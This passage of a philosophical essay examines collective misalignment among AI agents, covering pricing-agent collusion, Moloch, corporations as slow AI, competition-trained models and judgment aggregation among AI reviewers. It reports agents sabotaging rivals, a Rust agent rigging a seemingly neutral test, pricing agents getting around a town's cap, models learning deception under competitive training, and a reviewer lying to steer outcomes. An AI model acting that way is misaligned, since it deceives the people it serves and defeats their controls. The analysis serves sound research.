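| Not settled | The conflict was still unresolved |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But more capable models weren't always gentler. Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, often shut out the other agents before agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the two losers gave up what their users had asked for.

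Anthropic modelled the experiment on something it had seen in real use. But it chose instructions that couldn't all be carried out and used copies of one model, so the percentages don't indicate how often agents will fight elsewhere. They do show that groups with the same conflicting instructions can have very different outcomes.

On the agent view, the group was not misaligned while its members fought, because no collective agent existed and no single goal explains what the three did together. Individual agents might have been misaligned, since no user had asked for sabotage. The tournament is harder to classify, because the agents agreed on a test, accepted its result and acted on it together, which comes close to having a shared belief and goal. List would probably require more than this, since he doesn't count cooperation alone as group agency. But if the tournament did create a collective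 agent, its goal went against the instructions of two of the three users. On the agent view, the group would then be misaligned in one of the more peaceful endings, even though it was not misaligned during the worst fighting.

The conflict view gives three members with mutually exclusive goals a score of 1, the maximum, before any of them acts. This starting score is the same for the model that nearly always made peace and the models that kept fighting. After a tournament, the score falls to 0 if the losers have really dropped their goals, because no conflicting goals remain. So the score describes the instructions well but misses the difference in conduct that the experiment found.

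The relational view can account for that difference once someone names a target, such as what the three users would jointly endorse. They would hardly accept an endless fight over software they all need, and two of them would object if one agent prevailed by force. A truce in which the agents clean up and ask a person to decide fits the target better, and it also preserves people's ability to steer. The tournament might or might not fit, because the users could be glad to have the fastest version or could object that nobody had asked them.

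### Does "misaligned" then just mean "bad"?

If something can be misaligned without having goals, almost anything harmful might count as misaligned. A volcanic eruption that buries a village makes people worse off, nobody would vote for it, and nobody can stop it. If that makes the eruption misaligned, the term is just a technical way of saying that something bad happened.

Saying what a collective is misaligned with removes part of the problem. When the pricing agents got around the town's price cap of 9, they went against a vote and kept the shops open, so "misaligned with the vote" doesn't mean "bad". But the volcano would still count as misaligned, so the relational view also needs a limit on what kinds of things can be misaligned.

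One reasonable rule is to call a population misaligned only if its effects come from agents, human or artificial, even if the population itself isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different consequences. If the town bans the delivery fee, the pricing agents add a packaging fee, whereas a volcano doesn't change how it erupts when someone builds a wall. Calling a population misaligned, and not just bad, therefore implies that the harm may return in another form when someone blocks it.

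Claims that a population is misaligned can be precise enough to test without identifying a goal that the population holds. For example, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) gives a theory of when conformity will trap a population of individually aligned agents in a misaligned state for a long time. It also identifies tipping points at which a few hostile agents can cause a shift in the whole population that lasts after they stop.

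The agent view can also define misalignment too loosely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if any undesirable goal makes a system misaligned, then a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned. An argument about catastrophe needs a narrower definition, and the paper considers defining misalignment as giving far too little weight to some ways in which humans could lose power. So the agent view needs a rule for which deviations count as misalignment, just as the relational view does.

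### Does the agent view leave out the worrying cases?

In gradual disempowerment, every AI system may do what its owner asks, and in the flooded consultation, every submission is truthful. Neither case needs a collective agent, so on the view that misalignment requires one, neither population is misaligned.

A defender of the agent view can answer that these cases already have names, such as "market failure" and "structural risk", and that the established names come with known remedies. "Misaligned" could then keep its more specific warning that something is pursuing the wrong goal and may resist correction. The defender can also argue that the misalignment lies in the members. Each pricing agent serves its seller and gives no weight to the customers, so each may be misaligned with society even if the market isn't.

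Examining each member works for the pricing agents, but not when the harm depends on how individually acceptable actions combine. If "misaligned" applies only to agents, Großmann's point that alignment at one level doesn't carry over to the next often can't be stated, because there may be no agent at the higher level. Among existing terms, "market failure" doesn't fit a public consultation, and "structural risk" doesn't specify which target the system has missed.

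The agent view would also make "misaligned" depend on whether a collective is an agent, which may have no single answer. Two investigators could agree on every fact about a market and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because one used a more detailed model. But the agent view is right that wanting the wrong thing differs from producing it without wanting it. We can keep this distinction by saying that an agent "has misaligned goals" and that a population "is misaligned with" a target we name.

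### Who is responsible, and what would help?

The three views direct attention to different people and different repairs. For the fight over the software, they suggest the following:

| View | Who might be responsible | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The group, if it is a collective agent of the right kind, and otherwise its members or the people behind them | Changing the agent's goals or breaking up the group |
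| Relational | Nobody automatically, because blame needs a separate argument | Changing the conditions, for example by making agents stop and ask a person when they find rivals at work |
| Conflict | Whoever gave the clashing instructions | Reconciling the instructions or giving each agent its own copy of the software |

Being an agent isn't enough to be responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that the agent must also be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs, and control its choices. Animals have goals but fail the first requirement. Many companies meet all three, and List thinks holding a company itself responsible can fill what he calls a responsibility gap. After the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet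 the law held nobody responsible to a fitting degree. List argues that such cases support corporate liability in civil and even criminal law.

A company has assets to fine and may have an ethics committee that outsiders can reason with, but the three pricing agents have neither as a group. Calling them a collective agent could put the blame on something no penalty would affect, while the sellers who deployed them kept the money. List himself warns that wanting to fill a gap in responsibility doesn't make something responsible. Nobody can sensibly blame a hurricane, for example. He would also ask who operated, authorised or designed the system, which in this market leads to the sellers and the agents' developers.

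List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transfers of liability can plausibly fill a gap only when there is an independent case for holding the group responsible. That case would be hard to make for three sellers who never agreed on anything.

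The relational view avoids the difficulty by separating repair from blame. It fits well with strict liability, under which owners pay for harm even if nobody can prove fault, and which List accepts as a fallback. The sellers could then owe the customers compensation even though none of them asked for a price of 20. But "the system is misaligned" can become an excuse for people who could have acted differently, so anyone who uses the word this way still has to ask who those people are.

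The conflict view's remedy can make matters worse. The simplest way to stop the pricing agents' goals from clashing is for them to agree, and they have agreed on a price of 20. The score for the whole market would fall to 0 if someone then persuaded the customers to want that price too.

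## Can the market, the corporation or "Moloch" be the misaligned agent?

When a system does harm that none of its members wanted, people often attribute a goal to the system itself. They say that the market "wants" profit, or that a company "wants" growth whatever its staff think. The agent view of misalignment requires something with a wrong goal, and the system then fills that role. Companies may literally have goals, since List counts many of them as agents. The claim is harder to defend for a market, which has no board and makes no joint decisions. One way to test whether attributing a goal to a system explains anything is to ask what it predicts.

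### Planning, selection and getting stuck

"The market wants profit" could describe at least three mechanisms, and in the pricing case they lead to different results.

The first is planning. Suppose one owner buys all three shops and charges 20, the price that brings in the highest total profit, 100. The owner holds a goal that explains the price.

The next is selection. Suppose the agents never calculate. Each charges a price that its seller fixed at the start, sellers who earn nothing go out of business, and new sellers with other fixed prices keep arriving. If three shops charge 12, 16 and 20, the eighteen customers who will pay 12 all go to the cheapest, which earns 36, and the other two go out of business. Selection favours profitable sellers at every step, yet the sellers' total profit is 36 instead of 100, so treating the market as if it wanted profit would predict the wrong price.

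The last is a stable equilibrium, a pattern that persists because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Suppose each agent matches any price cut before the next customer arrives and ignores any rise. An agent that cuts from 20 to 19 then sells a third of eleven units and earns 33 instead of 33.3, and an agent that raises its price loses its customers. So the price stays at 20. The same agents with the same goals could also stay at 10, 14 or any other shared price from 10 to 20, depending on where the market started.

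As in the test for a collective agent, changing the conditions helps to tell these mechanisms apart:

| Mechanism | If a unit's cost rises from 10 to 14 | If new participants replace all the old ones at once |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The owner moves to 22, where profit is now highest | The price depends on what the new owner wants |
| Selection | The shop charging 12 loses money and closes, and the cheapest shop that covers its cost takes over | The same process continues, since it works by replacing sellers |
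| Equilibrium | The price stays at 20, because no agent gains by raising it first | The price may settle elsewhere, since the newcomers need not share the old expectations |

### Moloch

The best-known name for a system that seems to want what nobody in it wants is Moloch, from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Goedecke, a fellow blogger, counts the essay among the most influential pieces of writing for AI researchers this century. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrificed children, and Alexander took the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He uses it for what he calls multipolar traps, in which people compete for one thing and some of them find that they can get ahead by giving up something else they value. The others must then do the same or drop out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the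 thing they gave up.

In one of Alexander's examples, rats settle on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to look for food outbreeds the rest, and eventually no rat makes art, though none of them wanted that. Survival and reproduction play the part of the goal, starvation selects among the rats, and the pattern continues whichever rats are alive. Alexander thinks a garment maker with rivals that charge less is in much the same position. An owner who would like to pay the workers more has to raise prices, and customers leave.

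Another of his examples doesn't depend on competition. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the system, but it is a stable equilibrium because each person expects the others to enforce it. It would survive if citizens were replaced one at a time, since each newcomer would learn the rules from the rest, but a wholly new population might never adopt them.

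Alexander distinguishes between competition that eliminates anyone who holds back and weaker competition that only keeps a bad arrangement in place, as he thinks happens in education and science. But he calls both Moloch, and a reformer needs to know which one they face. A garment maker that raises wages alone goes bankrupt, and so does a group that raises them together if a rival outside the group keeps wages low. The citizens of the shock country, by contrast, could all stop shocking themselves at once if they trusted one another to do it.

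According to Goedecke, Alexander personifies the dynamic "for rhetorical effect". Alexander himself writes in the essay that picturing the system as an agent makes it plain how far it is from being one. Still, the personification suits his remedy, a "Gardener", which is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. Goedecke summarizes the reasoning as the claim that in the long run the only way out of a multipolar trap is to become unipolar, with one power in charge.

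The pricing case shows the risk of this. Putting one owner in charge of all three shops ends the competition, and the owner charges 20. Central control helps only if the controller has the right goals, and if it doesn't, no rival is left to limit the damage.

### Corporations as slow AI

Companies look like a better candidate for an artificial agent with the wrong goal. Two science fiction writers separately compared companies to such an agent in December 2017. Both started from a thought experiment about an AI that pursues one harmless-sounding goal until it has ruined everything else. The AI usually makes paperclips, but in Elon Musk's version it picks strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields.

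In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to hackers in Leipzig, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated the invention of artificial intelligence to some time between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began letting anyone register a company for a fee. On his account, companies have different overt goals, such as brewing beer or selling insurance, but all share the implicit goal of generating revenue. A company that fails to make money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Staff are as replaceable as the cells of a body, and a company can dispense with even its chief executive. Revenue thus functions as the company's goal, bankruptcy and takeover select for companies that meet it, and the pattern persists even when every member is replaced.

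The last point is the most convincing part of the comparison, since a company often does keep to its course after everyone who set it has left. The claim about revenue is weaker. Stross says that money is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals, but mammals don't breathe as much as they can, and a company that must earn enough to survive may have plenty of room to pursue other things. *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed*, by the blogger act65 (2025), is otherwise harsh on corporations but mentions the clothing company Patagonia and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose missions include environmental or social aims.

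It also matters whether a company pursues profit or revenue. In the pricing case, a single owner who wanted the highest revenue would charge 15 instead of 20, because that brings in 225 instead of 200. Stross says a company pursues several agendas at once, including profit, expansion into new markets and the wishes of whoever is in charge. That is realistic, but the more agendas we allow, the less the comparison rules out.

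Stross then moves from single companies to a whole "ecosystem" of car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers, whose side effects include about one and a quarter million deaths in road accidents a year. A car maker could hold a goal because it has managers and accounts, but the ecosystem has neither. His own details suggest that car use persists partly because it makes people dependent on cars. Cars encourage suburbs, where buses and trams work badly, so people there need cars. That would explain why car use persists without the ecosystem wanting anything. The lobbying he describes does involve planning, but by particular companies and aimed at particular laws.

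In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) argues that corporations, like the strawberry-picking AI, lack "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He grants that the people who run companies have this ability, but he thinks capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and presses them to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides. Growth serves as the goal here, and some of the selection happens inside managers' heads, as they adopt the market's standard as their own.

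Chiang ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism. This makes sense only if their current managers could change course and stay in business. Alexander's garment maker couldn't, however much insight he had. The two writers therefore disagree about how much freedom competition leaves managers, and the answer must differ between industries. Chiang's main examples are Google, Facebook and Amazon, whose market dominance alarms him. Companies with few serious rivals should have more freedom than most, so it is fairer to blame the people who run them.

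Chiang also suggests that technologists imagine ruthless AI because they run ruthless companies. In his reply, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander accepted the likeness between such AI and companies, but saw both as examples of a broader category, the optimisation process. Evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. The term is so broad that it obscures the difference between evolution, which works by selection, and a company's finance department, which works by planning. As for Chiang's suggestion, the reason people fear something is poor evidence about whether it is dangerous.

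### Keeping the pattern and dropping the person

We can describe such systems without giving them a goal. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, studies processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who advised Critch on the concept, explains that such processes are easier to understand through roles, such as producer and consumer, and the structure of a market than through what particular firms do.

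Critch's main illustration is a story about a "Production Web". Companies adopt AI tools that manage staff, and those that automate more slowly fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from outside. People at first enjoy a wealth of cheap goods, then find that they can't stop the companies, and finally die out as the companies use up farmland, water and oxygen. Critch retells the story twice with the same ending, first with engineers automated before managers, then with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed.

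A control loop plays the part of the goal. Here it is the competitive pressure to produce, which rewards faster production and removes slower producers, including human ones. Critch warns against treating the process as an agent, which he thinks would add more confusion than it's worth. For readers who insist on doing so, he offers an informal definition that requires the process to cut across the boundaries of its members and tend to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. A group of people heading to a restaurant would nearly meet this definition, though few people would say that the group has a mind.

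Distinguishing the agents from the process helps in choosing what to change. Someone who looks at the agents will try to give every company's AI a strong aversion to harming people, while someone who looks at the process will try to reduce the competitive pressure or find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary, but he leaves open how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

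Critch's story combines badly aligned members with a bad process, so it can't show how much harm the process would do alone. The companies in it don't serve their shareholders faithfully. Their real objectives are opaque networks of numbers, tuned to whatever produced good business results in the early days. If each company's AI did serve its shareholders faithfully, the disaster might not happen, because shareholders need oxygen too. It might still happen, because shareholders are not everyone, and no single company can save the oxygen by using less of it while its rivals use more. This last argument works for shared resources.

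Anyone who calls a pattern "robust" should also say what kind of interference it survives. In the pricing case, if someone closes Ada's shop, the other two agents still charge 20, and replacing Ben's agent with one from a different developer may change nothing either. But any one seller can still bring the price down by undercutting the others, so the high price is robust against the loss of a member but not against a price cut.

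### Is the comparison with AI fair?

A company relies on people to think, and adding people helps only with work they can divide. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of tens of thousands who voted on each move over the internet. A large group is not necessarily cleverer than its best member, so experience with corporations may tell us little about a machine that outthinks everyone. This objection is sound for companies staffed by people. It weakens as AI systems take over the thinking, but then the danger comes from the ability of those systems, and the corporate form explains less of it.

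Companies also face restraints, and act65 lists three that people usually mention: bureaucracy and staff who object, dependence on customers and a stable society, and slowness, which gives others time to react. act65 argues that automation removes each of them. An algorithm that trades shares is "a corporation in a box", with no colleagues to object. It needs no customers and can profit from chaos, and in a flash crash (a sudden collapse in prices) algorithms can destroy billions in value within minutes.

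Stross's examples suggest that outside checks were already slow. The European Union's rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files that can track them, would have been a good idea in the mid-1990s but took effect in 2011. Uber had been spreading for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. He adds that industries often capture their regulators, because the people who understand an industry well enough to regulate it tend to come from it.

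The reply about automation is a good one for companies, because a firm without dissenting staff does behave more like a single planner with one goal. But it doesn't follow that a market full of such firms has a goal, just as three perfectly obedient pricing agents don't make up a fourth agent. A trading algorithm is also a poor example of a system whose goal nobody holds, because it still has an owner who chose its target and can switch it off.

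The blog Nintil objects instead that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and argues that making them 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. In the pricing case, the effect depends on how kindness is distributed among the agents. Suppose all three agents still match one another's prices, but each gives a weight of 5% to the customers' total gain and 95% to its own seller's profit. The price that suits every agent best falls only from 20 to 19. Now suppose that two agents remain entirely selfish and the third cares only about customers. It charges 10 and competition forces the others to match it, so customers gain more than they do from three slightly generous agents. In the garment trade, competition works against a generous employer, because higher wages raise its prices and customers go elsewhere.

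### What "Moloch's Bargain" found

The kind of selection that changed the rats is probably weak among today's AI models. The commenter random developer notes that natural selection needs variation, inheritance, limited resources, and traits that affect reproduction. A language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, normally stay fixed once it is in use. Developers build new models on what worked in the last generation, but this is a slow form of inheritance. Training can have the same effect much faster if developers train a model directly on whether it beats its competitors.

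El and Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studied what such training does. They optimised language models for competitive success in three simulated settings, where the models wrote for sellers, election candidates or social media accounts seeking an audience's approval. The title goes back to Alexander's essay, which Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* traced through the paper's bibliography. Success and bad behaviour rose together:

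| Setting | Gain in success | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou conclude that market pressure can systematically erode alignment and create a race to the bottom.

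The percentages are relative increases, so they don't show how common the bad behaviour was. A rise of 188.6% could take disinformation from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 in 100 to about 58. The audiences were also simulated, and real voters might reward lies more or less than simulated ones. The figures also don't separate the effect of competition from the effect of seeking approval. A monopolist's model trained on the same audience might also learn to exaggerate, and only a comparison of models trained with and without competitors would show how much competition adds.

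The experiment does show that competitive success is a risky training signal. It rewards whatever wins, and an instruction to be honest did not prevent the models from learning that some dishonesty wins. This is a finding about individual models, because each one departed from an instruction it had received. The bearer of the misalignment is therefore a single model, and the alignment target is ordinary. The source of the goal is ordinary too, because the researchers chose the training signal. Of the three mechanisms, the researchers were using planning, with the contest score as their measure.

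The election results give a reason to doubt that the market as a whole has a separate goal. Vote shares add up to 100%, so a candidate can gain only if others lose. If every candidate used an equally well-trained model, nobody's share need rise, but the extra disinformation would remain. This is Alexander's trap, and no total is rising that could count as a goal of the electorate or the contest. To find evidence of a shared goal, a researcher would have to block the deceptive route for all the models and see whether they found another way to keep some market-wide quantity at the same level.

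### When the figure predicts something

Explaining behavior by a goal is justified when the goal lets us predict what will happen under conditions that nobody has yet tried. By that standard, "this company wants revenue" can be a good explanation. It implies that a new chief executive will soon pursue much the same policies as the old one, and that a company barred from one profitable practice will look for another. An investigator could check both predictions, and could find companies for which they are false.

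"Moloch" explains much less in the pricing case. For the sellers, a price of 10 fits Alexander's trap exactly. Each seller undercuts the others to win customers, but all end up with the same share as before and no profits. The trap would therefore lead to a price of 10, but customers complain about a price of 20, which the agents reached by ceasing to compete. Blaming Moloch for both prices explains neither, because a word that fits any outcome can describe it only afterwards.

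The equilibrium account does better, and it doesn't need a figure like Moloch. It implies that the price will stay at 20 if Ada's shop closes and drop to 10 if the town opens a shop that sells at cost. The account would be wrong if the town opened that shop and the three agents held their price without losing customers.

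## Can sound judgments by each member add up to an incoherent collective?

Unlike the three pricing agents, some groups of AI agents vote, because their developers want several checks on one decision. Such a group looks like a better candidate for a collective agent than the pricing agents' market, but it may have no coherent view even when every member reasons perfectly.

Suppose a company has three AI reviewers check its outgoing payments. They must approve a payment only if the customer consented to it and it is lawful. They disagree about one payment:

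| Reviewer | Did the customer consent? | Is it lawful? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but by majority vote the group finds that the customer consented, that the payment is lawful, and that these are not both true. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in courts, where three judges might have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant had broken it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argued that it can affect any group that has to answer connected questions.

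The votes can take place at different times. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A majority could reject the cuts that the party's earlier votes require. AI agents that settle questions one at a time over several weeks could contradict their earlier decisions in the same way, even though no single vote would look wrong.

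### Why changing the voting rule doesn't solve it

List and Pettit considered every rule that turns members' yes-or-no judgments into a group's judgments. They wanted the group's judgments to meet three standards:

- *Complete:* for every proposition in question, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- *Consistent:* the group never accepts both.
- *Deductively closed:* the group accepts any proposition in question that follows from the ones it has accepted.

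They also set three conditions for the rule:

- *Universal domain:* the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member meets the three standards.
- *Anonymity:* it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity:* the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

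They proved that no rule can satisfy all these conditions for two or more members if the questions include two independent propositions, such as consent and lawfulness, and whether both are true.

The payment case contains most of the proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, propositions with the same number of supporters get the same result. "The customer consented", "the payment is lawful" and "these are not both true" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of each, so it denies each condition while accepting that both are met, which is also a contradiction.

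The same argument works for any larger odd number of reviewers if we add them in pairs, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything. In an even-sized group, half the members can accept "both are true" and half can deny it. The rule must then treat a proposition and its negation alike, which is impossible if the group has to accept exactly one of them.

The theorem resembles Arrow's result about preferences. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) derives Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from a theorem about judgments.

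Later work relaxed the conditions and asked which sets of questions can lead to inconsistent collective judgments. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) reviews the results. If each member's judgments are consistent, majority voting gives consistent results unless the questions include three or more propositions that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. The three propositions in the payment case form such a set.

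Dietrich and List dropped the anonymity requirement, so a rule could favour some members over others. They found that for most sets of questions with this feature, the only remaining rules either always adopt one fixed member's judgments or always reverse them. The exceptions are sets with very restricted logical connections, and the payment questions are not among them.

If the questions are so closely connected that a chain of inferences leads from any proposition to any other, a rule that decides each question only by the votes on that question and respects unanimous judgments has to copy one member, even if it treats different propositions differently. If the group can leave some questions open but must still accept whatever follows from its judgments, such a rule has to pick out a fixed set of members and accept exactly what they all accept.

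### Ways out

Real groups get by because they give up one of the conditions. Here is what some common procedures would do with the disputed payment:

| Procedure | Consent? | Lawful? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the two conditions and infer the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote only on whether to pay | No view | No view | No |
| Vote on consent, then on paying, and infer lawfulness | Yes | No | No |
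| Vote on lawfulness, then on paying, and infer consent | No | Yes | No |
| Defer to A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defer to B | Yes | No | No |
| Say yes only if all three do, and otherwise no | No | No | No |

Voting on the conditions, or premises, gives the group a coherent view with reasons, but it sends the money even though two of the three reviewers, B and C, think the company should not pay. The group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet a majority accepts each condition. Similarly, if the company also required the amount to match the invoice, and each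 reviewer doubted a different condition, voting on the conditions would approve a payment that no reviewer would make.

Voting on premises also gives members a reason to lie. C thinks that the payment is lawful but should not go ahead. If C votes that it is unlawful, the group finds it unlawful by two votes to one and the company keeps its money, as C thinks it should. An agent that cared more about the right outcome than about accurate reporting would do this. List reports that a rule removes the opportunity for this kind of lying only if it decides each question based solely on the votes on that question, and if an extra vote for a proposition never counts against it.

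Voting on the conclusion gives the result most reviewers want, but leaves the group without a reason to give for it. If the recipient asks which condition the payment failed, the group can't name one, because for each condition, most reviewers think the payment met it. List agrees with Pettit that coherent judgments matter partly because people need to be able to contest a group's decisions.

The company can also rank the questions and let earlier answers limit later ones. In the table, changing the order changes the group's reason for refusing, and taking the question of payment last reverses the refusal. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result. List notes that an order may be justified when some propositions are more basic than others, such as constitutional principles compared with ordinary laws.

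A collective that defers to one member will always give coherent answers if that member is coherent. List and Pettit observe that companies do something like this when they give directors authority, and they suggest limiting such power to cases where the votes conflict and allowing appeals. Among AI agents, the natural choice would be a supervising agent, but its mistakes would then go unchecked, which is presumably what the company used three reviewers to avoid.

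The last rule in the table is the most attractive for payments. It treats all reviewers equally, its verdicts on these questions never contradict each other, and no reviewer gains by lying. It breaks systematicity, because two votes are too few to establish consent but enough to establish that the conditions are not both met. That makes sense where wrongly paying is worse than wrongly refusing. However, the group will often record as false things that most reviewers believe, including that this customer consented.

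Two other rules don't settle the case. The first accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of the members do. With three reviewers, all three must accept it, so the group has no view on any question and the payment waits. The second picks the coherent set of answers that has the smallest total difference from the members' own answers. Here A's, B's and C's sets of answers tie.

### Can a group without a coherent view be misaligned?

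All three reviewers faithfully apply the company's instruction, so each is aligned with it, although some must be wrong about the facts or the law. Whether the group is also aligned depends on which view of misalignment we take.

The agent view compares a group's own goals with a target. If the reviewers vote on every question and keep all the results, the group has no coherent judgments that could guide its actions. The same thing can happen to goals because, as List points out, accepting a proposition can also mean wanting it to be true. Most members might want to raise wages, most might want to cut prices, and most might want to avoid doing both. There would then be no collective goal to compare with the target, so on the agent view the group could not be misaligned even if it sent money to a fraudster. The relational view still gives an answer, which depends on whether the money left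 the account.

A working system can't stay incoherent for long. Payment software has to send the money or hold it, so one of the votes must take effect. The software's developer therefore chooses among the procedures in the table, perhaps without noticing. If the code releases the money once two reviewers have ticked each box, the company is voting on premises. If the company then pays out against the reviewers' advice, a critic should look at the code before blaming any of the reviewers.

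The dilemma also offers some support to people who think that groups can have minds of their own. In the version with three conditions, a group that votes on each condition and pays has coherent judgments and acts on them, but no member holds all of those judgments and every member would refuse to pay. If the group kept working this way, its judgments would explain its behaviour better than any member's would. A group that lacks a view because it follows its members too closely can therefore acquire one by following them less closely.

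### Reviewers who line up

Contradictions can also disappear when the members' disagreements follow a certain pattern. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) described one such pattern, called unidimensional alignment (unrelated to AI alignment). It holds when we can line up the members in a single order so that, for every proposition, all who accept it stand on one side of all who reject it.

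Suppose a stricter reviewer, D, replaces C and says no to both questions. The reviewers now line up from lenient to strict:

| Proposition | A | B | D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer consented | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The payment is lawful | Yes | No | No | No |
| Both are true | Yes | No | No | No |

The majority's answers match B's. With an odd number of members lined up this way, the majority always agrees with the member in the middle, because a proposition's supporters fill one end of the line and its opponents the other, and neither side can be a majority without the middle member. If that member is consistent, so is the group. The original reviewers can't be lined up this way. Only A accepts both that the payment is lawful and that the customer consented, so A must stand at one end. Putting B next to A separates the two who think the payment is lawful, and putting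 C next to A separates the two who think the customer consented.

Three copies of one model that always gave the same answers would meet the condition trivially. Copies with instructions that differed only in strictness would probably come close. But copies don't always agree, since language models generate text partly at random. Suppose each of three copies independently answers yes to each of the two questions with probability 0.9. The chance of the pattern that A, B and C produced is then 6 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1², or about 4%, so a company that processed 1,000 payments could expect about 40 contradictions.

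The more reliably copies agree, the more they share their mistakes, so they lose the independence on which Condorcet's jury theorem relies. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) applies the theorem to voting among language models and limits it to questions with few possible answers. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when they err independently, but 80% of the time when they always agree.

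Anthropic calls AI agents "low variance", based on its own experiments. When 30 agents using the same model started building a game together, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time even though they could communicate. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that discussion doesn't fully override a model's starting tendency, since the majority in a group usually took the position that the model gave when asked directly.

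A company that uses three copies of one model therefore gets coherent decisions partly by giving up the independent checks it wanted. Different models seem better for risky payments, as long as the company decides beforehand what to do when the votes contradict one another.

### What happens in groups of language models

Experiments with groups of language models have mostly studied whether the groups reach good answers, rather than how often their judgments contradict each other. They show that a group's answer can depend on who speaks first. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one stronger and two weaker agents debated questions, and speaking first gave an agent more influence over the final majority. Accuracy was 68.78% when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.43% when it spoke last, a small but statistically significant difference.

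*AI Tour Meeting* (2026) instead found an advantage for later speakers. Three agents planned a trip in 50 simulated meetings, which the researchers repeated with the agents in different speaking positions. When the agents wanted different things, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than from the first. When they wanted the same things, position made no significant difference. The findings are compatible because the first speaker in a debate can influence what others think is true, while later speakers in a negotiation already know what the others want.

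Order matters for moral judgments too. *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation* describes an experiment in which models from 2025 or earlier assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, answering either at the same time or in turn. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, report that the order of answers affected the results. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports that in larger populations of identical agents, the final opinion could depend on how many agents held each opinion at the start, though not for every model or question. A definition of a collective's judgment as what its members conclude after talking must therefore specify how the conversation starts.

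Groups also fail to share what their members know. Researchers test this with "hidden profile" tasks, where the facts everyone has point to a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by sharing facts that they alone hold. In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four members must choose where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that West City has a bridge and well-stocked hotels, but only one knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

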